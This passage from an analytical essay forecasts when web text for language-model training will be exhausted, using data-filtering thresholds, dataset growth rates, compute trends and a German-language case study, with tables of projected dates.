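The estimate of the stock has changed less. A May 2026 copy of Epoch AI's summary still gave 300T tokens. According to the page that lists the models, Common Crawl contains hundreds of trillions of words before filtering, about ten times as much as the largest training datasets. This count is higher than the 130T tokens in the 2024 paper, probably because it includes repeat visits to the same pages.

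The next table therefore uses the stock from the 2024 forecast but updates the demand, starting from Qwen3's 36T tokens in April 2025 and applying each of the newer growth rates.

| Share of text kept | Effective stock | Date at 2.7 times a year | Date at 3.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15T | Before April 2025 | Before April 2025 |
| 3% | 46T | 2025.6 | 2025.5 |
| 7.4% | 113T | 2026.5 | 2026.2 |
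| 10% | 153T | 2026.8 | 2026.4 |
| 20% | 306T | 2027.5 | 2027.0 |
| 40% | 612T | 2028.2 | 2027.5 |
| 46% | 704T | 2028.3 | 2027.6 |
| 100% | 1,530T | 2029.1 | 2028.2 |

With these rates, the central date moves from 2028 to 2027. But the rates may be too high for the largest datasets. From Llama 3 to Qwen3, the largest disclosed dataset grew by a factor of 2.4 in a year, the same rate as in the 2024 forecast. For the following four months, Epoch AI lists Kimi K2 with 16T tokens, EXAONE 4.0 with 14T and GLM 4.5 with 23T, all less than Qwen3's total. At a growth rate of 2.7 times a year, the largest dataset should have reached about 150T tokens by October 2026, or about 240T at 3.7 times a year.

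One entry, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from August 2025, does reach that level. Its listed dataset size is 150T tokens, compared with 23T for the smaller gpt-oss model. The larger number was probably estimated from training compute. The model uses about 5 billion parameters for each token, so at 6 operations per parameter, the listed 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to process about 160T tokens. Some of that compute may have gone into repeated passes or later stages of training, so the 150T figure is weak evidence that OpenAI had collected that much text.

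If the largest dataset instead stayed at 36T until October 2026 and then resumed growing by a factor of 2.7 a year, every date in that column would be about 1.4 years later, and the central date would be late 2028. Much of the uncertainty thus exists because the biggest developers don't disclose details of their datasets, and a better definition of quality can't resolve that part.

Epoch AI is more cautious than the table. In *AI in 2030*, it expects existing public text and other kinds of data to allow at least a few more years of growth, and says human-written text might run out by 2030. It also warns that dataset growth could change significantly as developers turn to synthetic data and train models on their own reasoning.

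Growth in compute could also slow. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year and will reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. If compute would otherwise grow 4.5 times a year, it would grow only about 3.2 times a year once runs stop getting longer. Compute-optimal datasets would then grow 1.8 times a year, and keeping 40% of web text instead of 10% would delay exhaustion by 2.4 years.

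Chip supply could also slow the growth of training datasets. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Training runs can grow faster than that for a while, because the largest ones in 2025 used only about 2.5% of installed capacity. If they eventually grew no faster than chip sales, compute-optimal datasets would grow by 1.6 times a year, and the same change in threshold would move the exhaustion date by three years. The threshold could therefore matter more in the 2030s than it does now, if there is still unused text to admit.

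### Whether developers would still filter at exhaustion

A developer about to run out of text has a strong reason to lower the threshold, but removing the filter entirely would probably still be a mistake. In Mohri and colleagues' extrapolation, unfiltered text overtakes the RefinedWeb recipe only at about 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 20 times the compute expected at exhaustion. If compute grows by 4 to 5 times a year, it would reach that level about two years after exhaustion.

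The 100% row at the bottom of the threshold table comes much closer to that point. A compute-optimal run on 1,530T tokens, the effective stock with no filter, would take about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. So filtering might be barely worthwhile by the time the whole unfiltered web ran out. The agreement is partly luck, since both figures are rough, but it suggests that the 100% row describes a possible late stage of scaling rather than a choice open to developers in 2028.

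The best threshold probably loosens as compute grows. Mizrahi and colleagues found that, for the rule-cleaned pages behind DCLM-Baseline, the best share to keep rises with compute to the power of 0.14. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, that share and the stock would both grow by 23% a year. In the rule, s would then be about 0.09, and the wait for exhaustion would be about a third longer.

Extending their formula to 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP gives a best share to keep of about 62%. The RefinedWeb rules keep an estimated 46% of the web before that selection, so the result is 29% of the raw text, which is within the forecasters' 10–40% range. But the same study's formula for Nemotron-CC would reach 100% at about 10²⁵ FLOP, which some training runs have already passed. The two fits differ too much to support a precise threshold for 2028.

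### A language with a smaller web

For a model trained only on German, the same rule gives dates most of which have passed. The table compares a run of 1 trillion tokens, the length used for LLäMmlein, with three selections from the German web text that Aynetdinov and colleagues used. It assumes four passes over the text and growth of 2.4 times a year. The figure for coherent text also assumes that documents passing that filter are of average length.

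| German text kept | Unique tokens | Value after four passes | Exhaustion compared with a run of 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest selection | 28 billion | 104 billion | 2.6 years earlier |
| Coherent text | 230 billion | 850 billion | 0.2 years earlier |
| All cleaned text | 385 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.4 years later |

The choice of threshold moves the exhaustion date by three years, about as much as for the web as a whole. Even the loosest threshold leaves only a few months of growth beyond an already completed training run. A German dataset as large as Qwen3's 36T tokens would need about 25 times the effective text in the bottom row.

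Finding more pages could help as much as loosening the filter. If the indexed web holds four times as much German text as Common Crawl, in line with its roughly fourfold lead in total pages, the exhaustion date comes 1.6 years later. If English makes up 20% of the web instead of 45%, the average stock in other languages is 3.3 times as large as Common Crawl suggests, which adds another 1.4 years. These two corrections may partly overlap. A developer short of German text can also train on English, so exhaustion comes later for a multilingual model that speaks German than for a model trained on German alone.
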